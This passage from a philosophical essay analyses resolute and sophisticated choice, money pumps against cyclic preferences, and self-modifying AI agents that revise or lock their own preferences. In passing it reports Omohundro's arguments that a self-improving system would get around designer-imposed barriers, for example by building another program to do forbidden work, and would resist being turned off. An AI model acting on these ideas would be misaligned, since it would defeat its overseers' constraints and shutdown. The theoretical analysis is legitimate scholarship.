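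The graded example allows such a bargain. Ending after two steps is also better than taking none for both the starting agent and the agent after one step. The starting agent values it at 2 rather than 0, and the agent after one step values it at 7 rather than 1. The starting agent would rather stop after one step, and its successor after two. If the starting agent dictates the plan, they stop after one, but a negotiated plan might go further. It would then also need the cooperation of the agent after two steps, which would have to accept 7 when it could get 9.

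An agent with cyclic preferences could add a rule of its own, such as keeping its present design whenever that is permissible. It would then choose the plan that leads to A in both trees. In Tree 1, the rule would be enough even for a naive agent, which would refuse the first offer and have no more choices to make. In Tree 2, a naive agent with the rule would refuse the seal and B, but once only C and A were left, A would no longer be permissible and it would take C. To end up with A in Tree 2, the agent needs both the rule, to choose A, and the resolve to keep to that choice.

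### Making resolute choice computable

The simplest way to be resolute is to compare all the plans at the start, choose one and never reconsider. Jaffray calls this "the dictatorship of the initial Self". He points out that the best plan may be impossible to compute even for decision trees of moderate size, because the agent has to compare every plan directly. Backward induction avoids this work, but it relies on separability, which a resolute agent gives up. Jaffray therefore looks for forms of cooperation that keep some of the advantages of backward induction.

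His example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent dislikes unknown probabilities, so it would rather bet on red than on black or on yellow. Before a fair coin is tossed, the agent can commit to a bet that pays 100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The coin makes the probability of winning exactly one third, whatever the proportion of black to yellow. This bet also pays a small bonus, win or lose.

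The agent can also wait for the toss and then bet on black after heads or yellow after tails, which is the same bet with twice the bonus. But once the coin has landed, the unknown proportion matters again, and the agent would bet on red instead, which carries no bonus. A sophisticated agent foresees this and commits itself early, so it gets less than it could have had, whatever the coin and the ball turn out to be. Jaffray calls a plan "dominated" if another available plan never does worse and sometimes does better, and he wants the selves to cooperate at least enough to avoid such plans.

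The weakest form of cooperation Jaffray considers is "justifiable choice", in which each self agrees only to rule out moves that belong to no undominated plan. The agent then applies backward induction to the rest of the tree. Jaffray shows that this protects the agent from money pumps and from paying to avoid information.

One can apply this to the two trees by counting A minus as dominated by A. In Tree 1, the agent rules out the last swap, from B to A minus. If it accepted the first offer, it would also accept the second, because it prefers B to C, and would end up at B. It prefers A to B, so it refuses the first offer and keeps A. In Tree 2, it rules out the seal. It would take C at the last offer, so it accepts B at the one before and loses design A. This modest commitment saves the fee in both trees, but the agent keeps its original design only in Tree 1.

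Justifiable choice can still lead to a dominated plan, because an agent may combine moves from several good plans into a bad one. To prevent this, Jaffray has the agent choose among whole plans. The agent assigns various sets of probabilities to the events and uses ordinary backward induction to find the plan with the highest expected gain for each set. All these plans are undominated. Then, working back from the end of the tree, each self picks the plan it actually prefers from those still available. The final plan is undominated and reflects the preferences of all the selves to some extent, though the agent has compared only a small number of plans.

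Jaffray thinks it unrealistic to expect unlimited cooperation of this kind, since a self might have to accept something far worse than it could get alone. In his last version, each self rejects any plan that falls short of the best one it could enforce by more than a fixed amount. The procedure may then fail, because some self may reject every undominated plan. It also requires all the selves to measure value by the same utility function. The agents in the graded example don't, so the same fixed amount would mean something different for each of them.

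### Do people keep to their plans?

Economists have tested whether people are resolute by studying their choices involving risk. Asking people about their plans is a difficult way to test this. Hey and Lotito note that the question may itself prompt people to plan, and that forcing them to do what they said would turn the task into one of precommitment. Hey and Lotito therefore relied on choices and bids.

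In one of their trees, a participant first chose between two options. The first paid £31 with a 25% chance and £1 otherwise. The second gave a 25% chance of getting to choose between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50, and paid nothing otherwise. Many people like the £50 gamble best when they look at the whole tree but would prefer the certain £30 if they got to choose. A naive participant with these preferences passes up the first option, then takes the £30 if given the choice. A resolute participant also passes it up but takes the gamble if given the choice. A sophisticated participant foresees taking the £30 and so picks the first option, which pays £1 more whether or not the 25% chance comes up.

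For each of the 50 participants, Hey and Lotito fitted a model of risk preferences under each way of choosing and selected the one that made the person's answers most likely. They classed 25 participants as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. Among the 28 who most clearly departed from expected utility theory, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated. Hey and Lotito had expected resolve to be difficult, and suggest that participants may have managed it because they had to spend 15 minutes on each set of four trees.

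Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task and found more resolute people. Their 71 participants, mostly students in Rome, each completed 27 problems. In each one, they divided €40 between a left and a right branch, and a random draw with known probabilities selected one branch. They then divided the money on that branch between two further branches, and a second draw determined which amount they could win. They were paid for one problem, picked at random at the end.

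The table shows what the four types would do in one of these problems if they were moderately risk-averse and distorted probabilities in the usual way. The first draw has a 60% chance of picking left. If it does, the second draw has an 80% chance of picking left.

| Type | Put on left at first | Put on left again |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 |
| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 |
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 |
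| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 |

The naive and the resolute person start in the same way, but the naive one works out the second division afresh.

Hey and Panaccione found that the resolute model fitted best for 39 participants, the sophisticated for 16, the naive for 9 and the myopic for 7. For 35 of the 71, however, no model fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5% level. This is partly to be expected, because the naive, resolute and sophisticated models predict the same behaviour for anyone who conforms to expected utility theory. Of the remaining 36, 61% were resolute. Among the 35 participants whose choices clearly violated expected utility theory, the resolute model fitted best for 24.

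In simulations with one typical set of preferences, the method identified the naive and resolute types every time and the sophisticated type 97% of the time, but it mistook myopic people for resolute ones in 12% of cases. That error rate is too low to explain the result. The difference between the two experiments is a more serious concern. Half the participants were naive in one and about an eighth in the other, so resoluteness may depend a good deal on the task.

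Both studies infer that people were resolute if their later choices matched the plan that would have looked best at the start. But someone who worked out all the amounts at the start and never thought about them again would match that plan just as well as someone who felt tempted to change the amounts but didn't. Only the second person has done what the agent must do at the last offer in Tree 2.

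## Six ways of being resolute, for an agent that can rewrite itself

Whether resolve can protect incoherent preferences depends on what adopting a plan changes in the agent. Gustafsson finds six answers in the literature and argues that none works.

He tests them on a decision tree structured like Tree 2, where the plan is to keep A by refusing the seal and both permanent changes. The difficulty comes at the last offer, when only C and A remain and the agent prefers C.

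| Approach | Effect of adopting the plan | Ending in Tree 2 | Cyclic preferences afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | The agent follows the plan even against its preferences | A | Yes |
| Revision | The agent's preferences change to fit the plan | A | No, if the revision goes far enough |
| Constraint | The agent becomes unable to depart from the plan | A | Yes, but it can't act on them |
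| Second-order | The agent has a higher-level preference for being steadfast | A | Yes, at the lower level |
| Fine-grained | The agent cares whether an ending keeps to the plan | A | Only if one leaves the plan out of the description |
| Conservative | The agent follows the plan unless it prefers not to | A minus | Yes |

### Refusing what one prefers

On the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent refuses C at the last offer even though it prefers C to A. It keeps A for free, and its preferences don't change.

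Gustafsson thinks this last refusal is irrational, because the agent still prefers C after considering everything it cares about, including any value it places on keeping its plans.

The philosopher David Gauthier replies by comparing following the plan with what the agent could have expected if it had never adopted one. In Tree 2 it would have paid for the seal and ended with A minus, so the plan has made it better off. Gustafsson answers, following Michael Bratman, that this comparison no longer applies at the last offer, because A minus is no longer available and the agent prefers the one remaining alternative to the plan.

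An agent with cyclic preferences has a further reply. If it had to choose among A, B and C at once, it would prefer some other option to whatever it took, and Gustafsson's own Uncovered-Choice Rule would let it take A. So it can't always avoid choosing one thing while preferring another. Gustafsson could say that this is excusable only when it is unavoidable, and that at the last offer the agent can avoid it by taking C. But that answer assumes that the last offer is a fresh choice between two options, which a resolute agent denies.

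### Changing the preference

On the Revision Approach, which Gustafsson finds in McClennen's work, adopting the plan makes the agent prefer to carry it out. The agent now prefers A to each of A minus, B and C, so none of the three offers tempts it.

Gustafsson's main objection is that whenever an agent escapes a money pump by giving up its cyclic preferences, the argument against those preferences has succeeded.

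He also objects that the agent can now refuse the seal in two ways, either leaving its preferences alone or revising them. A decision tree should show all the agent's options, and the original tree omits the second, so the agent that revises is solving a different problem. One could add the option to the tree, but then one could also attach a penalty to it. If the penalty is large enough, the agent won't revise, and it will still face its original problem.

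If the agent reverses only its preference for C over A, a smaller cycle remains, because it still prefers A minus to B, B to C, and C to A minus. If it ever had A minus and no way back to A, it could be exploited again in the same kind of tree. To remove the cycle, it also has to reverse its preference for C over A minus, which leaves it ranking A first, A minus second, B third and C last. A defender might say that the repair is too small to discredit the original preferences, but it takes two reversals rather than one.

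### Removing the option

On the Constraint Approach, the agent can't depart from a plan it has adopted. Gustafsson traces this idea to Strotz and Hammond. In Tree 2, the agent keeps A because it can no longer accept B or C, though it would take C if it could.

Gustafsson finds this an implausible account of ability. People who have made a plan usually feel that they could still do something else, even if they never will. He also repeats his objection about missing options. Odysseus could sail past the sirens tied to the mast or untied, and these were separate options from the start. Likewise, an agent that removes its own later options does more than refuse the first offer, and one can put a price on the extra step too.

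The point about ability is weaker for a program, because its abilities depend on its design. If it deletes the code it would use to accept an offer, it can't accept, whatever its attitude to its plans. But this makes the other objection stronger, because deleting code is plainly a separate action.

### Caring about the plan

The Second-Order Approach leaves the agent's preferences among the designs unchanged and adds a preference about how it acts on them. The agent wants to be steadfast, and this outweighs its preference for C over A. Gustafsson objects that the axioms of expected utility theory apply to an agent's overall preferences, which already take into account a wish to be steadfast, so there is no need for a second level.

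If a defender keeps the wish out of the agent's overall preferences, the agent still prefers C overall but refuses it, which is the Counter-Preferential Approach again. If the defender includes the wish in those preferences, the result is the Fine-Grained Approach, on which outcomes include whether the agent kept to its plan, and the agent refuses C because it prefers to.

The cycle may then disappear from the agent's full preferences. The agent prefers C to A when no plan is involved, but at the last offer in Tree 2 it compares getting C and breaking the plan with getting A and keeping the plan. These outcomes are different from C and A alone, so under this description the agent may not violate any axiom.

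Gustafsson worries that this defence is too easy. Suppose someone pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. Their preferences seem cyclic, but one could always say that they value a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. If an agent may distinguish outcomes in any way it likes, no series of choices can be evidence that it is irrational. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other.

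He then argues that it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake. Whatever reasons the agent had for adopting the plan no longer apply at the last offer, and having once made a decision is not in itself a reason to act on it now. Even when the agent adopted the plan, it preferred C to A, apart from the plan itself.

In another version, the agent cares about avoiding exploitation rather than about its plan. It refuses the seal because buying it would mean being exploited. After that, nobody can exploit it, so this concern no longer affects its choices. Like an agent that follows Jaffray's justifiable choice, it saves the fee but ends at B.

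Gustafsson thinks that even this concern is irrational. At the first offer, the agent can foresee that it won't keep A for free, so it should regard that chance as already lost, and a loss it can't avoid is no reason to choose B over A minus.

These arguments go beyond the formal theory, as Gustafsson acknowledges, because they restrict what an agent may care about. Many people do care about finishing what they start, and they aren't obviously mistaken. But a defender of cyclic preferences needs the agent to care about its plan more than it cares about the difference between C and A, and to do so in every tree where its preferences would otherwise leave it worse off.

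An agent that can edit itself could also give itself such a concern because of its effects. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, mentions a similar case, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent might add a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and show this to others to deter them from harming it. In Tree 2, the agent itself would read the new preference. It could predict that it would refuse C, so it wouldn't need the seal. But giving itself a new preference is a revision, so the objections to the Revision Approach apply.

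### Following the plan in the absence of a preference

Under the much less demanding Conservative Approach, the agent follows its plan only as long as it doesn't prefer to do something else. In Tree 2, the agent prefers C to A at the last offer, so it would abandon the plan there. It can foresee this, so it pays for the seal like any other sophisticated agent.

Under this approach the agent never chooses against a preference, so Gustafsson can't object to it as he does to the Counter-Preferential one. Instead, he asks why it would be irrational to depart from a plan that one doesn't prefer to follow. The question matters for an agent whose preferences have gaps, but an agent with cyclic preferences has a definite preference at every offer in Tree 2.

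### The price of revising

Gustafsson's objection that revision is a missing option applies differently to an agent that can rewrite itself. Such an agent has the option, so a complete tree has to include it. The agent also needs computing time to find and test the change, and may get it wrong.

Suppose the agent is sophisticated and doesn't care about its preferences for their own sake. Keeping design A with new preferences is then just as good, in its view, as keeping A with the old ones. Let $f$ be the fee for the seal and $r$ the price of revising its preferences so that it will refuse both B and C. Both amounts are small enough that the agent would still pay them to get A rather than B. At the first offer it can do one of three things:

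- Buy the seal, and end with A less $f$.
- Revise its preferences, and end with A less $r$.
- Refuse the seal without revising, and end with B, since it would accept the second offer.

The agent likes the third option least, so it takes the cheaper of the other two. If the seal costs 5, the agent revises when revising costs 2 and buys the seal when revising costs 8. If revising were free, it would keep A and lose nothing.

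In this tree, a sophisticated agent can keep its cyclic preferences, and so be stable, only if it is exploited by paying for the seal. It can avoid the fee by revising those preferences, but then it isn't stable.

This also limits how much anyone can take from the agent. In Gustafsson's longer tree, an agent with cyclic preferences pays over $1,000,000 to keep what it has, but an agent that could revise for $2 would do that instead. An exploiter who knew the price of revising would ask for slightly less, and the agent would pay and remain incoherent. Gustafsson can set the price of revising as high as he needs because he only has to describe a possible situation, but an actual exploiter usually can't control that price.

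If the agent expects to meet the same tree repeatedly, it should compare the cost of revising itself with the total fees for the seals. If each seal costs 5 and a lasting revision costs 8, it would revise before the first of two such trees, provided it expects the second. If it believed each tree was the last, it could pay for twenty seals, 100 in all, when a single revision would have cost 8.

An agent that did care about its preferences would add the loss of them to the price of a revision. If that loss was as bad for it as losing 4, a revision priced at 2 would cost it 6 in total, so it would buy the seal for 5. Attachment to its preferences would make the agent both more stable and easier to exploit.

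The agent has to revise itself early. At the last offer, it can have C for free and prefers C to A, so it wouldn't pay for a change that made it keep A. The incentive to revise also depends on the tree. In Tree 1, the agent ends with C without paying, so it has no reason to pay for a revision that would keep it at A.

So far the agent has had only one revision to choose from. If it can edit its preferences freely, it might instead make itself prefer C to B. It would then refuse the seal and B, and end with C. If this change also costs 2, the agent can now have A for 2, C for 2, or B for nothing. Provided these costs are too small to reverse its preferences, it prefers A for 2 to B for nothing, B for nothing to C for 2, and C for 2 to A for 2. The Uncovered-Choice Rule still rules out the seal at 5, because the agent can keep A for 2. But the rule doesn't settle which of the other three options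 the agent should choose.

So an agent with cyclic preferences can have a clear reason to avoid the fee but no clear reason to adopt any particular set of coherent preferences. The design it keeps may depend on which edit it happens to consider first.

### What remains of the old preferences

The agent could build its own lock instead of buying the seal. This is the Constraint Approach with the missing option added. The agent would choose the lock if it cost less than both the seal and a revision. It would then still prefer C to A but be unable to act on that preference.

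Such a lock may be hard to build well. Omohundro warns that an intelligent system treats any barrier to a change it wants as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion against editing its own code, for example, it might build another program to do the forbidden work. He is talking about barriers that people impose, but the same difficulty arises for a lock the agent builds for itself, because at the last offer the agent will want C and have a reason to look for a way around the lock.

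The agent could also give itself a disposition to keep its plans even against its preferences. This would change how it decides without changing its preferences, so it would still count as stable. A sophisticated agent could have a good reason to do this at the first offer if it was the cheapest way to keep A. It would make itself choose irrationally later, by Gustafsson's standard, because it liked the outcome of those choices. A further problem is whether a successor would keep the disposition.

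In Tree 2, one can't tell these agents apart by the designs they end up with, since all of them keep A. To tell them apart, suppose that each of them later faces a simple choice between A and C, with no plan that covers it:

| Agent | What it prefers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Revised its preferences | A | Keeps A |
| Locked itself into A | C | Keeps A, because it can't change |
| Keeps plans against its preferences | C | Takes C |

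Revision ended the exploitation by making the agent's preferences coherent, so Gustafsson counts it as a success for his argument. The lock left the incoherent preferences in place but prevented the agent from acting on them. Only the counter-preferential agent both kept its preferences and remained free to act on them, but it had to refuse something it preferred, which was irrational if Gustafsson is right.

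The last case also shows that a resolute agent can escape money pumps without changing its preferences. Some people suspect that such an agent must have changed them, whatever it says, but an agent that had done so would keep A in this simple choice.

### From exploitable to coherent

The price comparison bears on a well-known prediction about AI. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, claimed that self-improving systems will converge on maximising expected utility, a design from von Neumann's work in microeconomics. Omohundro (2008) builds on this result to argue that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, unless its designers were very careful.

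In his lecture he explains why he expects systems to converge. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited, by which he means that it can lose resources without a compensating benefit by its own values. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste time and energy. Competitors in a market or in nature have an incentive to find such weaknesses, but they create pressure to fix only the ones they are actually exploiting. A system that can examine its own design will consider every possible weakness and want to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

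This condition can decide whether a system becomes coherent. In Tree 2, the agent removed its cycle when that cost 2 but kept it when removal would have cost 8. The outcome therefore depends on how the system's losses compare with the cost of the repair, and Omohundro doesn't say how they usually compare.

Omohundro's argument also assumes a lot about how the agent decides. A myopic agent never predicts a loss, so it never has a reason to revise. The forum post *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* makes this point more generally. It accepts that Omohundro may be right about a system that is already rational enough, but expresses doubt that every kind of AI system is or will become that rational.

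A resolute agent doesn't need to revise either. Rabinowicz considers resolute choice as an alternative to backward induction and accepts that a resolute chooser can't be exploited. The inference that an exploitable agent will become coherent therefore applies most clearly to sophisticated agents, which foresee the loss but can't prevent it by resolving to follow a plan.

### By whose standards is coherence better?

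Even if the agent foresees the loss, some critics doubt that its incoherent preferences can support the judgement that its incoherence is a defect. Losing the fee is bad, but the agent saw each trade that led to the loss as an improvement, so it is unclear why it should reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

An incoherent agent may be committed to very little. Suppose it is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It starts with two apples, sells one for $2, and uses the money to buy two more for $1 each, leaving it with three. It was indifferent to each trade, so it seems committed to indifference between two apples and three. It can also reverse the trades to go from three apples to two. If other goods have prices in dollars, the same problem extends to them. Such an agent can justify becoming less coherent as easily as it can justify becoming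 more coherent.

At the first offer, the agent in Tree 2 has a reason to revise its standards, because it prefers A less 2 to A less 5. But if it does revise them, it refuses C at the last offer, even though C is better than A by its old standards. By those old standards, it would then be better to undo the revision and restore the cycle.

This doesn't make the agent's reasoning at the first offer faulty. When its only options were the seal, one revision and B, it could rank the three endings without a cycle, and it ranked revision highest. The critics' objection is stronger when the agent asks which preferences would be best for it in general, because it then has to compare all the designs it could end up with, and those form a cycle. So a particular threat can move an incoherent agent towards coherence, but its preferences don't give it a standing reason to become coherent.

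People seem to become more coherent over time when someone points out an inconsistency. This may be because they keep what they care about most fixed and adjust the rest. An agent with the cycle in Tree 2 could do the same if its preferences for A over B and for B over C were firm and its preference for C over A was weak. The three-designs example doesn't give the agent any preference firmer than the others.

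### Is immunity worth having?

Gustafsson only needs a possible situation in which cyclic preferences lead to a loss, because he wants to show that they are irrational. A prediction about what AI systems will be like also depends on whether they will meet such situations, since an agent gains nothing from protecting itself against a situation it will never meet. An exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to make the offers. If the cycle concerned a rare mineral, for instance, only someone with access to the mineral could exploit the cycle.

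Exploiters can also use methods that work on agents with perfectly coherent preferences. Fraudsters give false information, investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and governments make threats. An exploiter who finds that an agent has no cyclic preferences may use one of these methods instead, so the agent might do better to put its effort into learning to recognise fraud.

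A self-modifying agent's cyclic preferences can leave it worse off even if no one exploits them. This gives the agent a reason to remove the cycles that its ordinary circumstances would trigger, but not the ones that only an ingenious opponent could find.

However, the cost of a revision includes the later losses it causes, as well as the work of making it. Suppose the agent reverses its preference for C over A. Its successor will then pay to swap C for A whenever it can, which the original agent considers a change for the worse. If the agent expects to lose 4 in this way, it should add 4 to the cost of revising. In the earlier example, the revision would then cost 6 instead of 2 and would no longer beat a seal costing 5.

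Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI system able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including those that resulted from its own improvement. An agent could have the same reason to fear a coherent successor with altered preferences if it expected the successor to be better at pursuing them.

Working out which act maximises expected utility is also intractable if an agent describes the world in enough detail. An agent that always behaved as if it had done the calculation would have to solve the same problem some other way. It could describe the world more coarsely or approximate the right answer, but then some incoherence might remain.

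Successful organisations often tolerate cyclic preferences. If the three members of a company's board hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The choices of a language model that mixed those rankings would also form a cycle. Many boards still decide by majority vote despite strong competitive pressure on their companies, presumably because the cycles rarely do much harm or because the advantages of voting outweigh it.

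Omohundro himself remarks that a whole can be irrational because its parts are rational and in conflict. It may then be hard to agree on a repair. Two of the three board members support each preference in the cycle, so a proposal to reverse any of those preferences would be voted down. An AI system that acts on several rankings at once might have the same difficulty rewriting itself.

Greater intelligence may not help, either. Many animals come closer than people do to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, possibly because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. An agent still has a strong reason to remove a cycle that makes it lose heavily and often, and more capable designers, human or artificial, will be better at finding such cycles. But this pressure towards coherence is strongest in the situations an agent is likely to meet, and it could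 become very weak long before the agent satisfied every axiom.

### How far would the repair go?

Critics point out that "coherence theorems" don't prove, as writers on AI often say they do, that an agent will end up with something worse than it could have had unless it maximises expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the axioms to expected utility, but it isn't about losses. Some results about betting do concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem does concern inferior policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

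Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that violating an axiom leads to a loss. They rest on assumptions that an agent might not satisfy, so they aren't theorems. One of these assumptions is separability, which a resolute agent rejects. Even if rationality requires separability, the arguments support a prediction about AI systems only if those systems obey it.

Omohundro tried to derive the expected utility theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. The critics find two gaps in his derivation. He ignores Completeness, so he assumes that a ranking without cycles orders every pair of options. He also ignores Continuity, and nobody has found a true money pump against agents that violate it. Gustafsson comes closest, with an agent that will pay a fixed amount to avoid a risk of disaster, however small. Such an agent may well be making a mistake, but it avoids the risk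 in return for its money, so it has no guaranteed loss.

Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences is less vulnerable to these criticisms than his other arguments, because it doesn't assume Completeness. His arguments for Transitivity and for the version of Independence that expected utility theory needs do assume it. An agent that revised its preferences to escape Tree 2 would therefore have a reason to give up its cycle, but Tree 2 would give it no reason to fill any gaps in its preferences.

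## Whether the commitment survives later modifications

An agent's resolve to keep its plans is part of its design, so a successor that can rewrite the design might remove it. Whether the successor does so depends on its preferences if resolve is a trait like any other. But if resolve is a rule that governs every choice, it also governs whether to delete that rule.

### Resolve as a trait

In the graded example, the starting agent most wants to take one step and stop. The agent after one step values stopping there at 5. Without its resolve it would continue to the end, which it values at 6, so it deletes the resolve if doing so lowers its payoff by less than 1. The starting agent can foresee this, so it can't rely on the plan. Like a sophisticated agent, it either refuses the first step and gets 0 or uses the lock and gets 4.

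If the starting agent could make its resolve hard to remove, it would give up as much as 1 unit of value to do so, because the plan is worth 5 to it and the lock only 4. But resolve that lasts only because it is hard to remove is another kind of lock.

A successor might also use the resolve for a plan of its own. The agent after one step would most like to stop after two. Suppose it loses 1.5 by replacing the old plan with "stop after two steps", and that deleting the resolve would not be worthwhile for the next agent. The agent after one step then gets 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 from the new plan, compared with 5 from the old one. So an earlier agent has more reason to redirect the resolve if later agents can't easily delete it.

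Tree 2 has the same weakness. At the last offer the agent prefers C to A, so it deletes its resolve and takes C unless deletion costs enough to reverse this preference. It foresees this at the start, so it buys the seal.

### Resolve as a rule

A plan covers every choice point the agent could reach, including any at which it could delete its resolve. The full plan behind "take one step and stop" therefore includes leaving the resolve in place. A successor that keeps the plan refuses to delete its resolve for the same reason it refuses the second step, however easy deletion would be.

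But it isn't obvious why the plan should bind the successor. The agent that exists after one step would have planned to stop after two instead. *On the Rationalist* denies that an intention creates an obligation in the way a promise to oneself might. The comparison with a promise seems especially weak when values change. If the successor counts as a different agent, it never made the promise, and if it counts as the same agent, it also received the promise, and the recipient of a promise can usually release the one who made it.

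A more promising answer is that the successor has benefited from the plan.

### Gauthier's test

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better if they helped each other harvest. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour, so he would gain nothing by returning the help. The neighbour knows this and won't help without a sincere assurance. The first farmer can't give one if he believes he will have sufficient reason to break it, so each harvests alone.

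Gauthier concludes that the farmer is wrong about what counts as a reason. In his view, the farmer should judge ways of deliberating by how well his life goes if he uses them, including the benefits of any assurances they let him give, rather than judge each act only by how well his life will go afterwards.

Gauthier thinks that people should keep a commitment if doing so leaves them better off than making none would have, and that otherwise they may break it. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise. But someone who offers \$100 for an object that the owner would have sold for \$50 should still pay the \$100 if the object is worth that much to him. Failed threats normally don't meet this condition, because carrying one out leaves the person worse off than if he had never made it.

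Gauthier also applies the test to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next day that would make you ill for a day. You get the money whether or not you drink. Gauthier thinks you should drink, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. An agent that could easily delete its resolve in the morning would have trouble forming the intention at midnight, because it would know that it wasn't going to drink.

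In the graded example, the agent passes Gauthier's test after one step, because keeping the plan gives it 5 and having made no plan would have given it 1. It should therefore stop and leave its resolve in place.

Gustafsson's reply to Gauthier about Tree 2 also applies here, since the agent can no longer go back to zero steps. Gauthier accepts that his comparison may involve something the agent can no longer have. He thinks the comparison still matters, because an agent that ignored it couldn't have made the commitment in the first place.

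Bermúdez (2010) argues in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory* that resolute choice can't guide action from the perspective that makes it seem compelling. Someone assessing the whole series can see that the plan produced 5 instead of 1, but after one step the agent has to decide whether to give up 6.

Another view is that it is rational for the farmer to make himself irrational, by convincing himself that he ought to return the help although he ought not to. Gauthier finds this position consistent, but prefers an account on which rational deliberation doesn't defeat its own purpose. According to *On the Rationalist*, his argument fails to rule the position out. A self-modifying agent could act on it by installing resolve as a trait, but its successor might then have an equally good reason to remove the trait.

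Parfit (2001) raises a related difficulty for Gauthier's original assumption that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. Parfit objects that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. In the graded example, resolve benefits the starting agent, but the agent after one step would do better without it.

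Gauthier admits that, because people deliberate from changing points in time, acting on good reasons can't always make their lives go as well as possible. He also sets aside cases in which someone reasonably changes their mind because their values have changed, so he doesn't claim that his test works for the graded example. Suppose the first step made the agent value zero steps at 5.5 instead of 1. The agent would then wish it had never adopted the plan, and the test would allow it to continue to the end for 6. The commitment survives Gauthier's test only if the successor, with its new values, still prefers having made it.

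### Wise choice

Rabinowicz first proposed the policy he calls "wise choice" in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995). A wise agent treats a plan as feasible only if it expects to carry it out if it adopts it, and then chooses among the feasible plans. It predicts its later choices separately for each plan, because adopting a plan may affect what it does later.

Suppose that after one step, the agent can delete its resolve but can't redirect it. If deleting it lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5, the plan to stop after one step isn't feasible, and a wise starting agent refuses the first step. If deleting it lowers the payoff by 3, the plan is feasible, and the starting agent takes the step and gets 5. In both cases, the starting agent only needs to predict whether its successor will keep the plan, and can leave open whether it ought to.

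According to Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, this policy differs from the other two because it rejects an assumption behind each. Sophisticated choice assumes separability, and resolute choice assumes that an agent can solve a series of choices as if it were choosing a whole plan at once.

Rabinowicz regards resolve as a form of self-control that people have to varying degrees. It is usually stronger over short periods, and training can improve it. He thinks it is good to have but that rationality doesn't require it, because whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values at the time. An agent that can't control its later choices may still choose rationally now.

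This is good advice for the starting agent, but it doesn't give the successor a reason to keep the plan. Unless adopting the plan has changed what the successor wants, a wise successor will delete its resolve if it can do so easily. A wise agent can therefore rely on the plan only if something other than resolve makes it secure.

Rabinowicz thinks that wise choice can be reduced to sophisticated choice by treating the adoption of a plan as a separate move at the start of the decision tree, though the reduction has drawbacks and limits. In his earlier work he rejected this treatment of resolute choice because a resolute agent, unlike a robot, has to decide again at each step whether to keep to its plan. The treatment seems more natural when an agent installs its resolve by editing its own code.

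### Gandhi and the pills

The graded example is a short version of a story in which the agent's values change much more gradually. Alexander (2012), in *Fences on a slippery (snowy) slope*, imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent less reluctant to kill. Gandhi would probably behave almost as before, so this seems a good deal. After each pill he gets the same offer.

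Suppose that, at each stage, Gandhi is comfortable with losing at most five more percentage points of his reluctance to kill. The original Gandhi plans to take five pills. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has 95% of his original reluctance, and he is comfortable with going down to 90%. The Gandhi at 90% is comfortable with 85%, and this continues until Gandhi is killing people.

He could avoid this by refusing the first pill, but it would be odd to turn down a million dollars over such a small change. Alexander suggests that he set a fixed stopping point in advance, called a "Schelling fence". It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate by choosing an option that stands out.

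The original version of the essay, *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, gives the example of someone playing a computer game who keeps deciding to play for ten more minutes and is still playing at sunrise. If he thinks about this early in the evening, he can commit to stopping at midnight, because it is a round number. At midnight he mustn't ask whether 12:10 would be better, because it will always seem better.

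Gandhi can precommit, as a sophisticated agent would, by arranging a penalty for taking a sixth pill. If he relies only on his decision to stop, he needs resolve, which a later Gandhi might remove.

Foresight can sometimes give him a stopping point that needs neither. Suppose there are 100 pills and that refusing one ends the offers. Each Gandhi would rather take one to five more pills in total than stop where he is, but would rather stop than take six or more. A Gandhi who has taken 95 pills goes on to the last. One who has taken 94 sees that another pill would lead to the hundredth, which is six pills away, so he stops. By the same reasoning, Gandhi would stop after 88 pills, after 82, and so on down to 4, in steps of six. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills and stops with four million dollars and 96% of his reluctance.

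A fence at five pills would earn him another million, but the Gandhi at 95% would want to remove it, since he could go on to ten and stop there. A fence at four would survive, because the Gandhi who reached it would stop anyway. But the result of foresight depends on the number of pills. If there were 96, the stopping points would be 90, 84 and so on down to 0, and the original Gandhi would refuse the first pill. To gain anything, he would need a commitment that his successors couldn't remove. He also can't work out the stopping points if he doesn't know how many pills there are or can't trust later Gandhis to look ahead.

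### The self-torturer

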